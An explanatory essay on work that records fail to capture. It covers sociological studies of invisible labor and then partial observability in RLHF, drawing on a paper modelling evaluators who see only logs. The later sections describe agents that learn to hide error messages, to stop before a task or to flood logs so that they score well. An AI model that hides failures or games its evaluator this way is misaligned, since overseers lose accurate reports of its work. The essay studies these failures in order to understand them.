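# Oversight signals that cannot see unrecorded contributions

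## What is a contribution that leaves no trace?

People and organisations judge much work after it is done, from the records it leaves. A manager preparing a yearly review reads tickets and messages, and a company training an AI model has people or other models grade transcripts of what the model did. A record is anything stored about a piece of work that someone could read later, and the evaluator is the person or model that assigns value to the work. An unrecorded contribution is an act, or a decision not to act, that improves a result but doesn't appear in the record the evaluator uses. Sociologists have studied such work for decades and call it invisible labor. Researchers who train AI systems face a closely related problem called partial observability, in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

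In an invented example, an engineer is on call for a payment service for one week, so its alerts go to her phone day and night. On Tuesday afternoon she glances at a configuration file that a colleague plans to release that evening. It allows 50 simultaneous database connections, but the service needs about 500 on a busy day. She tells the colleague when she meets him in the corridor. He corrects the number and releases the file, and the service handles Friday's peak traffic without an outage.

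A reviewer who reads the week's logs on Monday finds a one-line change under the colleague's name, a routine release, green dashboards and an on-call shift with no alerts. The logs would look exactly the same if the colleague had caught his own slip, so even a careful reviewer would naturally conclude that the engineer had a quiet week and the colleague did some minor upkeep. The engineer would have looked more useful if the week had gone worse. If she had missed the error and then repaired the service at two on Saturday morning, the logs would contain alerts, a long thread of messages, a fix with her name on it and a written post-mortem.

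A reader's comment on *The normal work of creating reliability* (2026), a blog post about how software systems stay up, gives a realistic example. The reader described an on-call engineer who noticed a problem at 2pm and fixed it before it could wake anyone at 2am, and observed that nobody writes that down.

### Recorded, shared and accessible

A usable definition of visibility comes from Meluso, Casari and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, who surveyed people working on software whose code anyone may read and change. Information about work is fully visible, on their account, when it meets three conditions:

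- **Recorded:** data about the task exists and someone has stored it.
- **Shared:** people other than the record's creator have received it.
- **Accessible:** the reader knows where to find it and has enough skill to understand what was done.

If any one of these fails, the work is invisible to that reader. Most work is partly visible, and a record that an experienced colleague can follow may mean nothing to a newcomer, so calling work "visible" always requires saying to whom. Meluso and colleagues also count underpaid or uncredited work as invisible, even when everyone can see it. Other writers disagree, and pay is a separate matter from what an evaluator can see.

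The corridor warning fails the first condition. Nobody recorded it, so no later search of the company's systems will find it. The only way to recover it is to ask the people involved. *The normal work of creating reliability* similarly concludes that interviews are probably the best source for software work in general, most of which people do alone at a computer.

Suppose instead that the engineer had sent her warning as a direct message. A record would exist, but the reviewer would not see it, because he or she reads only the incident tracker and the history of code changes. This failure is easier to repair, in principle, because someone can show the reviewer the message.

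Or suppose she had posted in the team's public channel that the limit was 50 and should be 500. The reviewer, not knowing what happens to a payment service when its connections run out, would take this for the correction of a typo. Meluso and colleagues note that specialised work is often the least visible, because experts spare everyone else from having to know the steps. Summary figures can also hide work. An availability figure of 99.99 percent is recorded, shared and easy to read, but it doesn't show who kept the service up or how.

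Prevention is a harder case than any of these. Even if the engineer put her warning in writing and the reviewer has read and understood it, its value depends on an outage that never took place. The reviewer has to estimate what would have happened without the warning, and no log contains that. An automatic check might have blocked the file, or Friday's traffic might have been light. In 1987, the organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event" because people work constantly to produce it, and the result is that nothing happens. *The normal work of creating reliability* adds that most people assume by default that systems stay up by themselves until somebody breaks them. People then treat green indicators as a reason to turn their attention elsewhere.

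### Is prevention unseen or unwanted?

Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their study of process improvement, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from an engineer at a car company. They concluded that most organisations reward last-minute rescues more than the training and maintenance that would have made them unnecessary. One project leader told them he had earned his promotions by delivering under duress.

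In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared government spending on natural disasters with American election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. This could mean that voters do not care about prevention.

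That reading may be wrong. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed Americans in two large national samples. A large majority wanted more spending on prevention even at the cost of other things, preferred it to relief, and favoured hypothetical candidates who had pursued it. Survey answers commit people to nothing, so they also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention, and found that these passed as often as other measures. They suggest that voters may hear less about prevention because, unlike relief, it doesn't follow a newsworthy event.

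The two sets of findings can both be true. Election results reflect both what voters want and what they know, whereas a survey question gives respondents the facts. So a low reward for prevention is weak evidence that people place a low value on it. The reviewer in the corridor example might value prevention above everything else an engineer does and still give this engineer no reward.

### No credit, too little, or the wrong name

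The reviewer can make different mistakes, which need different remedies. Leaving the warning out of the assessment gives the engineer no credit. Reading her message as a typing correction gives her too little. Praising her colleague for a well-timed fix gives him the credit she earned. Open-source workers reported all of these mistakes to Meluso and colleagues, including cases where maintainers (the people who control a project's code) claimed work they had not done.

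A reviewer can misplace credit and still assess the team as a whole correctly. If the reviewer values the averted outage properly but gives the colleague all the credit, only the division of credit within the team is wrong, so checking the reviewer's scores at team level would not reveal the error.

Evaluators also misplace responsibility for work they have watched being done. Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera (2024), in *The Recency Bias in the Attribution of Credit and Blame*, filmed students who each built the same Lego set alone, then spliced the films into "teams" of three, with each student shown building one part. Online participants acting as managers watched a film, learned whether the team had beaten the time limit, and chose one builder to hire. They earned a bonus if their pick had finished the set in time when working alone. The managers knew that the teams had been put together afterwards,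 so they had no reason to judge a builder's skill by position. Even so, when the team failed, they hired the last builder 14 percent of the time and the first builder 47 percent of the time. When the team succeeded, the rates were 36 and 40 percent, not a significant difference.

In the corridor example, the week was a success, so a bias against whoever acts last in a failure cannot explain why the colleague gets the credit. His name on the change is the better explanation. More generally, when an evaluator rewards the wrong person, we can attribute the mistake to the record only if we know how the same evaluator would have judged after seeing the whole process.

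### How AI systems are graded

The problem arises in AI training because language models learn much of their behavior from graded records. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

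The reward model assigns each answer a single number, r. Under the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points raises that chance to about 88 percent. For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose. Reducing the penalty pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. The choices can also come from another AI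 model or from a program that checks whether a task was done.

A reward model computes its score from the text it receives, so two pieces of work that leave identical text get identical scores, however different the events behind them were. The week in which the engineer warned her colleague and the week in which he caught his own slip leave the same text, so they get the same score.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. In another, developers reward a model for answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. They can reward the final result, which is called outcome supervision, or the individual steps the model writes on the way, which is called process supervision. If two mistakes in a worked solution cancel out, outcome supervision still gives it the full reward because the answer is right, whereas under process supervision a grader checks each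 line and marks down the faulty ones.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the outcome as a single coarse signal for a long chain of reasoning, which doesn't help locate an error. Step labels are more informative but cost more to obtain. At first people checked solutions line by line, but developers now generate many of the labels automatically, for instance with formal proof software. Lambert cautions that a step label usually indicates whether the step is correct, and a correct step may still not lead toward a solution.

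An AI judge is a language model prompted to score or compare pieces of work, often after writing a critique. Models trained to grade the individual steps of a solution are now an alternative to these judges. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small grader that was rewarded in training only for correctly predicting whether a solution's final answer was right, but that also learned to grade the steps. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions, it scored 85.2 out of 100. This was higher than much larger general models prompted as judges, including GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, but lower than OpenAI's older o1-mini.

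For the payment service, outcome supervision would reward a week without outages the same as any other quiet week. Process supervision would reward the colleague's one-line correction. An AI judge with the week's logs in its prompt would be in the same position as the human reviewer.

### When silence counts in the worker's favour

So far the gaps in the record have all counted against the person who did the work, but a gap can also count in the worker's favor. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers by typing commands, while the person grading it sees only a log of the output. The assistant can discard error messages before they reach the log, so when the log shows no errors, the grader can't tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the grader takes the absence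 of errors as a good sign, an assistant that hides its errors scores higher than one that lets them show, and training reinforces the hiding. In the paper's model, the grader compares observations and fills the gaps with a belief about what probably happened, and whether a gap helps or hurts the assistant depends on that belief.

Human managers can make the same mistake. Repenning and Sterman give an illustrative case in which a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each employee and pressures them to deliver. The employees find two hours by cutting breaks and the other four by skipping training and process improvement, which the manager does not see. Output rises by six hours' worth, and the manager credits the pressure with all of it, though it added only two hours of effort. The neglected training does not count against anyone until much later. Similarly, a reviewer who takes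 quiet weeks as a sign of vigilance will overrate an engineer who ignored the service all week and was lucky.

The claim to be tested is therefore that evaluators who rely on records infer a value for unrecorded work that is lower than its true value. Lang and colleagues call this shortfall underestimation error. Testing the claim requires some independent knowledge of what happened, such as a simulated environment, a task that an experimenter controls, or a diary to compare with the log. The claim would fail if evaluators mostly made generous assumptions about what the records left out. It would also be much less interesting if they misjudged the same work just as badly after watching all of it.

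## What kinds of work do records leave out?

Sociologists began with work in the home. Arlene Kaplan Daniels's article "Invisible Work" (1987) dealt with activities such as homemaking that many people do not think of as work. *Invisible Labor* (Lange, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) credits her with the term and summarises her reasons for calling this work invisible: nobody pays for much of it, few outsiders see it, and people associate it with women. The social critic Ivan Illich had described a similar idea, "shadow work", in 1981.

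The term "invisible labor" covered both unseen and unpaid work from the start. A father at home all day may see all the childcare the mother does and still not count it as work, and a better record would not change his mind. Later researchers often used the term for both, so we may learn very little about what records contain from a large figure for invisible labor.

In the 1980s Anselm Strauss, an American sociologist who studied paid work in hospitals, described articulation work, the coordinating and repairing that keeps other people's tasks on track. In a passage that Meluso and colleagues quote, his collaborator Susan Leigh Star later defined it as work that "gets things back 'on track' in the face of the unexpected", and added that rationalised models of work leave it out.

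Records often leave out the work of fixing a plan when something goes wrong, because people tend to design forms and logs around the planned tasks. Suppose a hospital has scheduled a scan for ten o'clock and an operation for noon, and the scanner breaks down at nine. A nurse rings another department to borrow theirs, delays the patient's medication and warns the surgeon. The hospital's records may show only a scan followed by an operation, as planned.

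### Seeing work through indicators

Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argued that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People always infer it from a selection of indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs. The indicators depend on the setting, and the people involved negotiate which ones to use. Star and Strauss expected changes in industry to lengthen the chain of inference from the indicator to the work, until some indicators became wholly abstract.

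A foreman who watches someone carry bricks has to infer almost nothing. A manager who reads that a team closed 140 support tickets last quarter has to assume that each ticket represented a real problem, that the person who closed it also solved it, and that the problem mattered. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and the manager may overestimate the team's contribution as easily as underestimate it.

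Star and Strauss described several ways in which work becomes invisible. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998), the introduction to the journal issue that carried their article, gives their examples. One is the domestic worker whom employers treat as a non-person. The employer sees a clean house and pays no attention to who cleaned it. Talking About Organizations, a podcast about classic studies of management, describes this as a case in which the product is visible and the employee is not.

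Nursing is an example of background work. Everyone on the ward can see the nurse, but much of what she does goes unnoticed as part of general care. A staffing list shows that she was on duty, but not what she noticed. Nurses have tried to name such tasks in a formal classification, which has had drawbacks of its own. Meluso and colleagues give the more recent example of content moderators, whose colleagues can see them working but can't see the effort of staying calm while reading disturbing posts.

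An abstract indicator can also hide both the worker and the work. Meluso and colleagues mention the number of users a software project has, or the number of countries those users live in. Like the payment service's availability figure, these numbers don't show the effort involved, in this case coordinating volunteers across the world. This can happen to high-status workers too. Nardi notes that Star and Strauss included among their examples American physicians, who were increasingly worried about health insurers' control over their practice.

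Star and Strauss also wrote about "going backstage", the sociologist Erving Goffman's metaphor for preparation out of the audience's sight. Nardi's example of work in invisible places is the reference librarian, who does skilled searching out of sight.

### Knowledge that passes by talk

The anthropologist Julian Orr described one such workplace in *Talking About Machines* (1996), a book that Star and Strauss cite. Orr accompanied Xerox technicians who repaired photocopiers at customers' offices. The company gave them manuals that led from a symptom or an error code through a series of tests to a repair. The manuals worked for faults that their writers had foreseen, but for other faults the technicians relied on stories about earlier repairs, which they told each other over meals and beside the broken machine.

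In one case, a copier's error code did not match its actual fault. The technician called in a more experienced specialist, and the two spent hours running tests and recalling similar cases until they had an explanation that fitted all the symptoms. They could then tell the story to other technicians, who would know what to look for.

A service record of that visit might list the customer, the hours and perhaps a replacement part. A reviewer comparing repair times would rate the two men as slow. If a colleague who had heard their story fixed the same fault in twenty minutes a month later, the reviewer would rate the colleague as fast. The benefit of the first repair would then be recorded under the colleague's name. Orr's ethnography explains how this knowledge spread but does not quantify its value.

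Michael Muller studied directory assistance at US West, an American telephone company whose managers considered the operators' work routine. According to Nardi, Muller found that operators often had to solve problems to turn vague requests into ones they could answer. For example, a caller might say that the heating had been cut off and ask whom to call. The designers of a partly automated system had worked from a standard, or "canonical", call that left out this variety, and their first prototype was poor. Muller's team redesigned it with visual tools meant for use with the workers, and changed which parts of the conversation the machine handled and which the operator handled. Customers and operators accepted the new version more readily, and each inquiry took less time.

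This is unusually good evidence because it compares a design that ignored the unseen work with one that allowed for it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of allowing for that work, because the redesign changed several things at once and a second version of a system is often better than the first for other reasons.

Muller also explained why the operators' skill had escaped notice. Managers had preconceptions about the job, and researchers had used methods that model repetitive tasks in great detail at the expense of breadth. Nardi quotes Muller's complaint that such techniques "do not let the researcher know that something has been left out". This is a serious problem for any evaluator because a log that never had a place for operators' problem-solving looks complete, with no gap like the one a missing page leaves in a numbered file.

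Sometimes an organisation discovers unseen work only by removing it, and sometimes it may not discover it even then. In September 1997, a senior Apple executive toured the company's library, which was about to close because of budget cuts, and said to its head, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" Nardi attributes the closure partly to the invisibility of the librarians' work. The story shows that executives placed little value on the library. To know whether they undervalued it, we would also need to know how Apple's engineers fared without it, and Nardi doesn't tell us.

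Asking workers what they do may not fill such gaps. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied artificial intelligence researchers, who described their work to her as programming and system design. They consistently left out meetings and other social activities, although the work would not have got done without them. Forsythe, borrowing a term from Star, called this "deletion". The researchers left out meetings because they did not regard them as real work, not because they wanted to hide anything.

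### Asking open-source developers

Most attempts to measure unseen work depend on workers' own reports. The survey by Meluso and colleagues is the most direct, because it asked whether other people knew about the work. They recruited 142 people through Twitter posts in the first half of 2022. To avoid attracting only people who already had views about "invisible labor", they advertised a survey about receiving credit. Respondents considered everything they had done for shared open-source projects over the past two years, including tasks other than writing code. They rated, on a five-point scale, how often two or more people had known about this work, how often one other person had known, and how often nobody else had.

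Meluso and colleagues concluded from a survey that about two in three tasks were invisible. People's later answers in a survey tend to drift towards their earlier ones, an effect known as anchoring, so the researchers asked a random half of the respondents about the most widely known work first and the other half about the least known work first. They then averaged the two groups' answers, on the theory that the truth probably lies between them.

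This figure counts a task as invisible even if exactly one other person knew about it, and that person may well have been the maintainer who hands out the credit. The arithmetic is also weak. Meluso and colleagues took the average ratings for the three questions and treated each as a share of the total. If a respondent gives the same answer to all three questions, whether "rarely", "sometimes" or "often", each gets a third, and two thirds of the work counts as invisible. The published result, 66.7 percent, is exactly what such uniform answers would give, so it should not be read as a count of tasks.

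The survey gives more convincing evidence that the order of the questions affected what people believed. Those who first thought about work that nobody knew of then rated credit as 30.5 percent more important than those who first thought about widely known work, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 50 percent. Meluso and colleagues suggest that calling a project "open" may similarly lead contributors to overestimate how much of their work others can see. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment varied only the order of the questions, so it did not test this.

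The other headline figure from Meluso and colleagues is that 50.1 percent of the work is uncompensated. This refers to credit rather than pay, and the survey defined credit as the project telling someone that you did something for it. In the study's summary, 50.1 percent is the share without compensation, but in the results it is the share that receives credit. The discrepancy matters little because both versions mean about half. The figure comes from average answers near the middle of a five-point scale, so it shouldn't be stated more precisely than that. They also report a margin of error of 5.5 percent, which would make sense for a random sample but not for people who happened to see a post on Twitter.

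Respondents who said their work was more widely known also reported receiving credit more often, with a correlation of 0.53. We would expect this if evaluators reward what they can see. But each person answered both questions in one sitting, and someone who feels unappreciated may answer both gloomily. Credit also makes work more widely known, which could explain the correlation.

These findings may be limited evidence about records, because the survey asked whether other people knew about a task, not whether anyone had recorded it. A record may exist that nobody reads. One respondent said contributions to the Linux operating system stay permanently in its public history, but hardly anyone looks because so many people contribute. Conversely, the engineer's warning about the configuration file would count as known to one person, although nobody wrote it down.

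In the written comments, one respondent complained that GitHub, a website that hosts code, counted only commits (saved changes to the code) in a project's list of contributors. The list left out reporting faults, reviewing other people's code and translating on other platforms. GitHub has since widened what it counts on people's profiles, but it still can't include work done elsewhere. Another respondent pointed out that counting also gives some people too much credit, because someone who adds a quick comment to a discussion gets as much as someone who spends hours writing up a problem.

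Lange and colleagues interviewed 19 contributors to open-source projects, mostly from projects that had won grants. They concluded that unrecorded social work, such as welcoming newcomers, helps projects keep their contributors and look credible to funders. The interviewees, many of them in leading roles, were judging their own projects, and the study had no comparison group of projects without such work. Lange and colleagues also call everything except commits "invisible", including answers in public forums that anyone can read as well as mentoring in private chat rooms.

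### Unpaid work that someone did record

Several well-known figures about invisible labor measure pay, which researchers connect to visibility. *Mechanisms of Invisibility* (2017), an article in the sociology of work, argues that culture, law and physical location can each obscure the fact that someone is working, and so help to lower the economic value of the work. Daniels's account also allows the reverse, in which people fail to recognise an activity as work because nobody pays for it.

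Close observation of work does not guarantee a better reward for it. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, review the history of scientific management, in which the engineer Frederick Taylor timed workers' movements and divided their jobs into small, measurable steps. This let managers see the work in great detail. According to critics they discuss, the workers lost their discretion, and employers came to regard their labor as less skilled and less valuable. Qin and Cheon also complain that studies of coordination and articulation work paid too little attention to who profits from that work.

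The best measurement of unpaid time comes from *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021), which studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small tasks, often to produce training data for AI, and anyone can complete them for a small payment. The paper defines invisible labor as unpaid activity that workers have to perform to do their paid work.

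One hundred workers ran a browser plugin for a week and completed 40,903 tasks. The plugin recorded which page of the site was open and whether the worker was typing, scrolling or moving the mouse. The study counted time spent on a task as paid, unless the task expired before the worker could submit it. It counted as unpaid the time spent on expired tasks, searching for tasks, writing to clients or checking earnings. Researchers disagree about whether breaks and reading instructions are paid work, so Toxtli and colleagues left both out, preferring to underestimate unpaid time.

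The median worker spent 67 minutes a day on tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activity, about a third of the total. Counting the unpaid time reduced the median hourly wage from $3.76 to $2.83. Unpaid time was spread unevenly across workers. Only 37 percent lost time to tasks that expired, but expired tasks had the highest median (4.5 minutes a day) and the highest average (32 minutes) of any cause of unpaid time.

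*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), a larger study, broadly supports this. It used logs of 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4 percent of the workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. The study attributed unpaid time to searching for tasks, working on tasks that workers then gave up on, and finishing tasks that were then rejected.

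Both studies could measure this work because it left traces. Amazon's official interface does not supply the data, but a worker's browser can record it. Clients see much less, and some of the work they miss probably helps them, such as the effort a worker puts into clarifying what the client wants. But most of the unpaid time is not an unrecorded contribution of this kind. In the plugin study, 97 percent of workers checked their earnings, which does not improve a client's data set. When a client rejected a task, the client had received the finished work and declined to pay for it. The findings are strong evidence that workers are not paid for all their work, but weak evidence that clients would value the work differently if they saw more of it.

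The plugin study is more useful as a check on self-reports. Before it began, the workers estimated how much unpaid work they did. Most guessed too high, with a median error of 14 percent, although earlier research suggested that they would guess too low. Part of the gap may come from activities that the plugin left out. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The measured median for all workers is 33 minutes a day, but when Toxtli and colleagues grouped workers by how they felt about their unpaid time, the groups that made up nearly all of the sample had measured medians between 56 minutes and almost two and a half hours. The size of the error is therefore uncertain, but we can't assume that people always understate this kind of work.

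Some work brings little reward even when it is fully recorded. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (2017), Babcock, Recalde and colleagues studied tasks that help an organisation but do little for the career of the person who does them. Their main example is serving on a university committee. When they asked 48 academics at Carnegie Mellon University how a junior colleague should spend extra time to win promotion, about 90 percent put research ahead of committee service. At another university, 3,271 academics were asked by email to volunteer for faculty senate committees, and 7 percent of the women and 2.6 percent of the men agreed.

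To test whether the women simply liked committees more, Babcock and colleagues put 150 students into anonymous groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, the group had two minutes for one member to click a button. If nobody clicked, each member received $1. If someone did, that person received $1.25 and the other two received $2 each, so everyone gained from a click but gained more if someone else made it. Women clicked 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

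The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 117 students in sessions of only men or only women. Women then clicked 2.71 times on average and men 2.67 times, and groups of men succeeded as often as groups of women. If women volunteered more because they had a fixed preference for helping, the all-female groups would have clicked more. Babcock and colleagues attribute the difference in mixed groups to an expectation, shared by men and women, that a woman will volunteer if one is present.

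In a third experiment, with 80 students, a fourth person saw photographs of the group and asked one member to click. In mixed-sex groups, this person chose any given woman 39 percent of the time and any given man 27 percent of the time. Both men and women asked women more often. Of those who were asked, 65.5 percent clicked, compared with 14 percent of those who were not.

In these experiments, the researchers fixed the payments in advance and the software registered every click, so no evaluator misjudged anything. University committees also keep lists of their members, and a promotion panel that gives service little weight usually knows who served. But the experiments suggest who would lose most if an evaluator also lacked a record. Taking notes, helping a newcomer settle in and sorting out confusion between two teams are jobs that everyone wants done but would rather leave to a colleague.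 If colleagues expect women to do them, a reviewer who sees only tickets and commits will tend to underrate women more than men, even if the reviewer treats every entry in the record alike.

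## When does a reward learned from records undervalue unseen work?

The studies of invisible labor show that records leave work out, but few can show how far an evaluator's estimate falls short, because nobody knows what the unseen work was worth. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem with a mathematical model of RLHF in which they set the true value of every outcome. This makes it possible to calculate the evaluator's error exactly and work out what an AI agent would learn from it.

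### From a record to a reward

The model treats an episode of work as a sequence of states, written s, such as "Python installed" followed by "NumPy installed". Each state has a numerical reward, which measures how much the evaluator would value that state if they knew about it. The true return, G(s), is the sum of these rewards over the episode.

The evaluator sees only a record of the episode, O(s), which other episodes might also have left. His or her belief about what happened, B(s | o), is the probability given to episode s after reading record o. The value of a record in the evaluator's eyes is the average true return of the episodes that might lie behind it, weighted by these probabilities:

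V(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

If a record is equally likely to come from an episode worth 10 or one worth 0, the evaluator values it at 5. The evaluator can be wrong about what happened, but would value any episode correctly if it knew the facts. The model therefore leaves out people who know about prevention or committee work but don't value it, which isolates the effect of not seeing the work.

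When the evaluator compares two records, o and o′, the probability that they prefer o follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with β × (V(o) − V(o′)) in place of the gap between scores. The positive number β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the record they value more.

Standard RLHF goes wrong at the next step. It treats each choice as a comparison of true returns, as if the evaluator had seen everything. With enough comparisons, the training procedure can convert the frequencies of people's choices back into differences in value, and so find a score for every episode, up to a constant that affects no decision. But the score it finds is the value of the episode's record:

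G_obs(s) = V(O(s))

Developers then train the agent to maximize its average G_obs, although they want a high average G. Lang and colleagues call these averages J_obs and J. They show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

An episode's underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs), and its overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G). An agent's average error is the average over the episodes it produces.

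If only two episodes share a record, the evaluator underestimates the better one by the probability given to the worse one, multiplied by the difference in value between them. So the evaluator undervalues unseen work when something less valuable would have left the same record and the evaluator considers that a real possibility. Other gaps in the record do no harm. For example, the agent that installs graphics software can succeed with its error messages switched on or off, and the log looks the same either way. Both successes are worth the same, so the evaluator can't misjudge their value, whatever the evaluator believes about which one happened.

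### A success that leaves no message

In the NumPy example, an agent has just installed the programming language Python on a user's computer. It can stop there, install NumPy (a library for numerical work) with default settings that print a message only if something fails, or install NumPy with a "verbose" setting that also prints a long report when it succeeds. The evaluator reads the log.

A successful install is worth 5 and a failed one −1. The evaluator dislikes reading long reports, which takes 1 off the value of a verbose success. Stopping is worth 0. (Python's own value is the same in every case, so it drops out.) In the experiments that Lang and colleagues ran, half of all attempts succeed, which gives these true averages:

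- Install quietly: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2
- Install verbosely: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5
- Stop: 0

The agent should therefore install NumPy quietly. If the attempt fails, the log contains an error, so the evaluator knows about it. If it succeeds, the log contains nothing about NumPy, the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. Let p_D be the probability that an evaluator who finds no message assigns to a quiet success. The evaluator then values the absence of a message at 5 × p_D.

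A quiet success is worth 5. A trusting evaluator, with p_D = 0.9, values silence at 4.5, which is 0.5 too low. Half of the attempts end in quiet success, and the evaluator judges the other half, the visible failures, correctly, so the average underestimation error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A doubting evaluator, with p_D = 0.1, values silence at only 0.5, which is 4.5 too low, so the average error is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. Lang and colleagues report these figures. For any chance of success p, the average error is 5 × p × (1 − p_D).

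The trusting evaluator's error is a ninth of the doubting evaluator's, so we might expect trust to produce a better agent. The table gives each option's true average value, followed by the average score each evaluator would give it.

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the trusting evaluator | Value to the doubting evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
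| Installs NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting evaluator scores stopping highest, so RLHF trains the agent to skip the install. An agent that stops gets 4.5 every time, while an agent that tries gets 4.5 only half the time and visibly fails the other half. The doubting evaluator scores the verbose install highest, so the agent learns to prove each success with a report that nobody wants to read. This lowers the true value by 0.5 on average.

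The agent learns to stop when the level of trust, p_D, is above 0.3, and to log verbosely when it is below. It does not learn to install NumPy quietly at any level of trust. Even an evaluator with complete trust, who does not underestimate quiet successes, scores stopping at 5 and the quiet install at 2. This is because a quiet success looks the same as doing nothing, while trying to install risks a visible failure. The quiet install could score higher than stopping only if the evaluator rated a logged error above an empty log.

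Lang and colleagues use a smaller example to show that the problem does not depend on how evaluators form beliefs. An agent has three actions, two of which normally leave the same record. The best action is one of these two, but it occasionally leaves the third action's record instead. The best action loses whichever record people's choices favour. If they favour the shared record, the other action that leaves it wins because it does so more reliably. If they favour the third action's record, the third action wins.

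The errors of 0.25 and 2.25 come from an agent that installs NumPy quietly. Lang and colleagues obtained such an agent only by correcting the training for what the evaluator could not see. The agents trained with standard RLHF had an average underestimation error of zero in both cases, because one had stopped doing the work that the evaluator would undervalue and the other had made it visible. An auditor who looked for undervalued work in these agents' behavior would find none, even though undervaluation had shaped what the doubting evaluator's agent learned.

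### Two ways for a worse agent to look better

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an agent with a reference agent, usually the one that is truly best. An agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference's and it looks better to the evaluator (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference's but it is truly worse (lower J).

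Correcting an evaluator's low estimate is normally good, and it counts as overjustification only when the agent also gives up real value. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student can explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning the next steps. If the student spends the whole hour on the past week, the advisor gets a fuller picture of the work, but they have no time left to plan. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people coming to depend on an outside reward to keep working at a task.

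Theorem 4.5 in the paper gives conditions under which training produces these failures. It assumes that a given episode always leaves the same record, that evaluators choose between records by the Bradley–Terry formula, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons and finds an agent with the highest J_obs. If this learned agent is not truly the best, and the truly best agent does not have the highest J_obs, then the learned agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

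The proof is short. In any single episode, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so overestimation minus underestimation always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over an agent's episodes gives

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The learned agent has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best agent, so the right-hand side is larger for the learned agent, and the left-hand side must be too. That requires more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

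The NumPy figures follow this rule. The doubting evaluator rates the verbose agent 1.75 above the quiet one, but it is actually 0.5 worse. The sum, 2.25, equals the underestimation that the long report removes. The trusting evaluator rates stopping 2.75 above the quiet install, but it is actually 2 worse. The sum, 4.75, consists of 4.5 in added overestimation and 0.25 in removed underestimation.

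An agent that skips the install therefore meets both definitions, and the paper's results table marks it as both. This seems too broad, since such an agent has justified nothing and reduces underestimation only by no longer doing the work. The word "deceptive" is also broader than one might expect, since it applies to an agent that stops after Python, which hides nothing and need not intend anything. The evaluator overrates this agent because they interpret the absence of a record favorably.

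Theorem 4.5 applies only when training has already favoured the wrong agent. It does not estimate how often that happens or which failure is more common. Undervaluing work changes what an agent learns only if it changes which option scores highest. In another of the paper's examples, the evaluator underrates the best action because it leaves the same record as a slightly worse one. Training still selects the best action, because the worse one sometimes leads to a bad result that the evaluator can distinguish.

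### When silence covers a failure

Silence in the log means something different in the example of the agent that can discard its error messages. After installing graphics drivers, the agent may go on to install CUDA, software for running computations on Nvidia's graphics chips. A success always appears in the log, so silence means the agent either stopped after the drivers or failed to install CUDA and hid the failure. A success is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6.

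Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and an evaluator who finds no message thinks a hidden failure is as likely as a decision to stop. The evaluator assigns −3 when there is no message and −5 when a failure is visible, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. This overrates each hidden failure by 3, or 1.5 on average across all attempts. The agent benefits from hiding errors unless the evaluator, finding no message, puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

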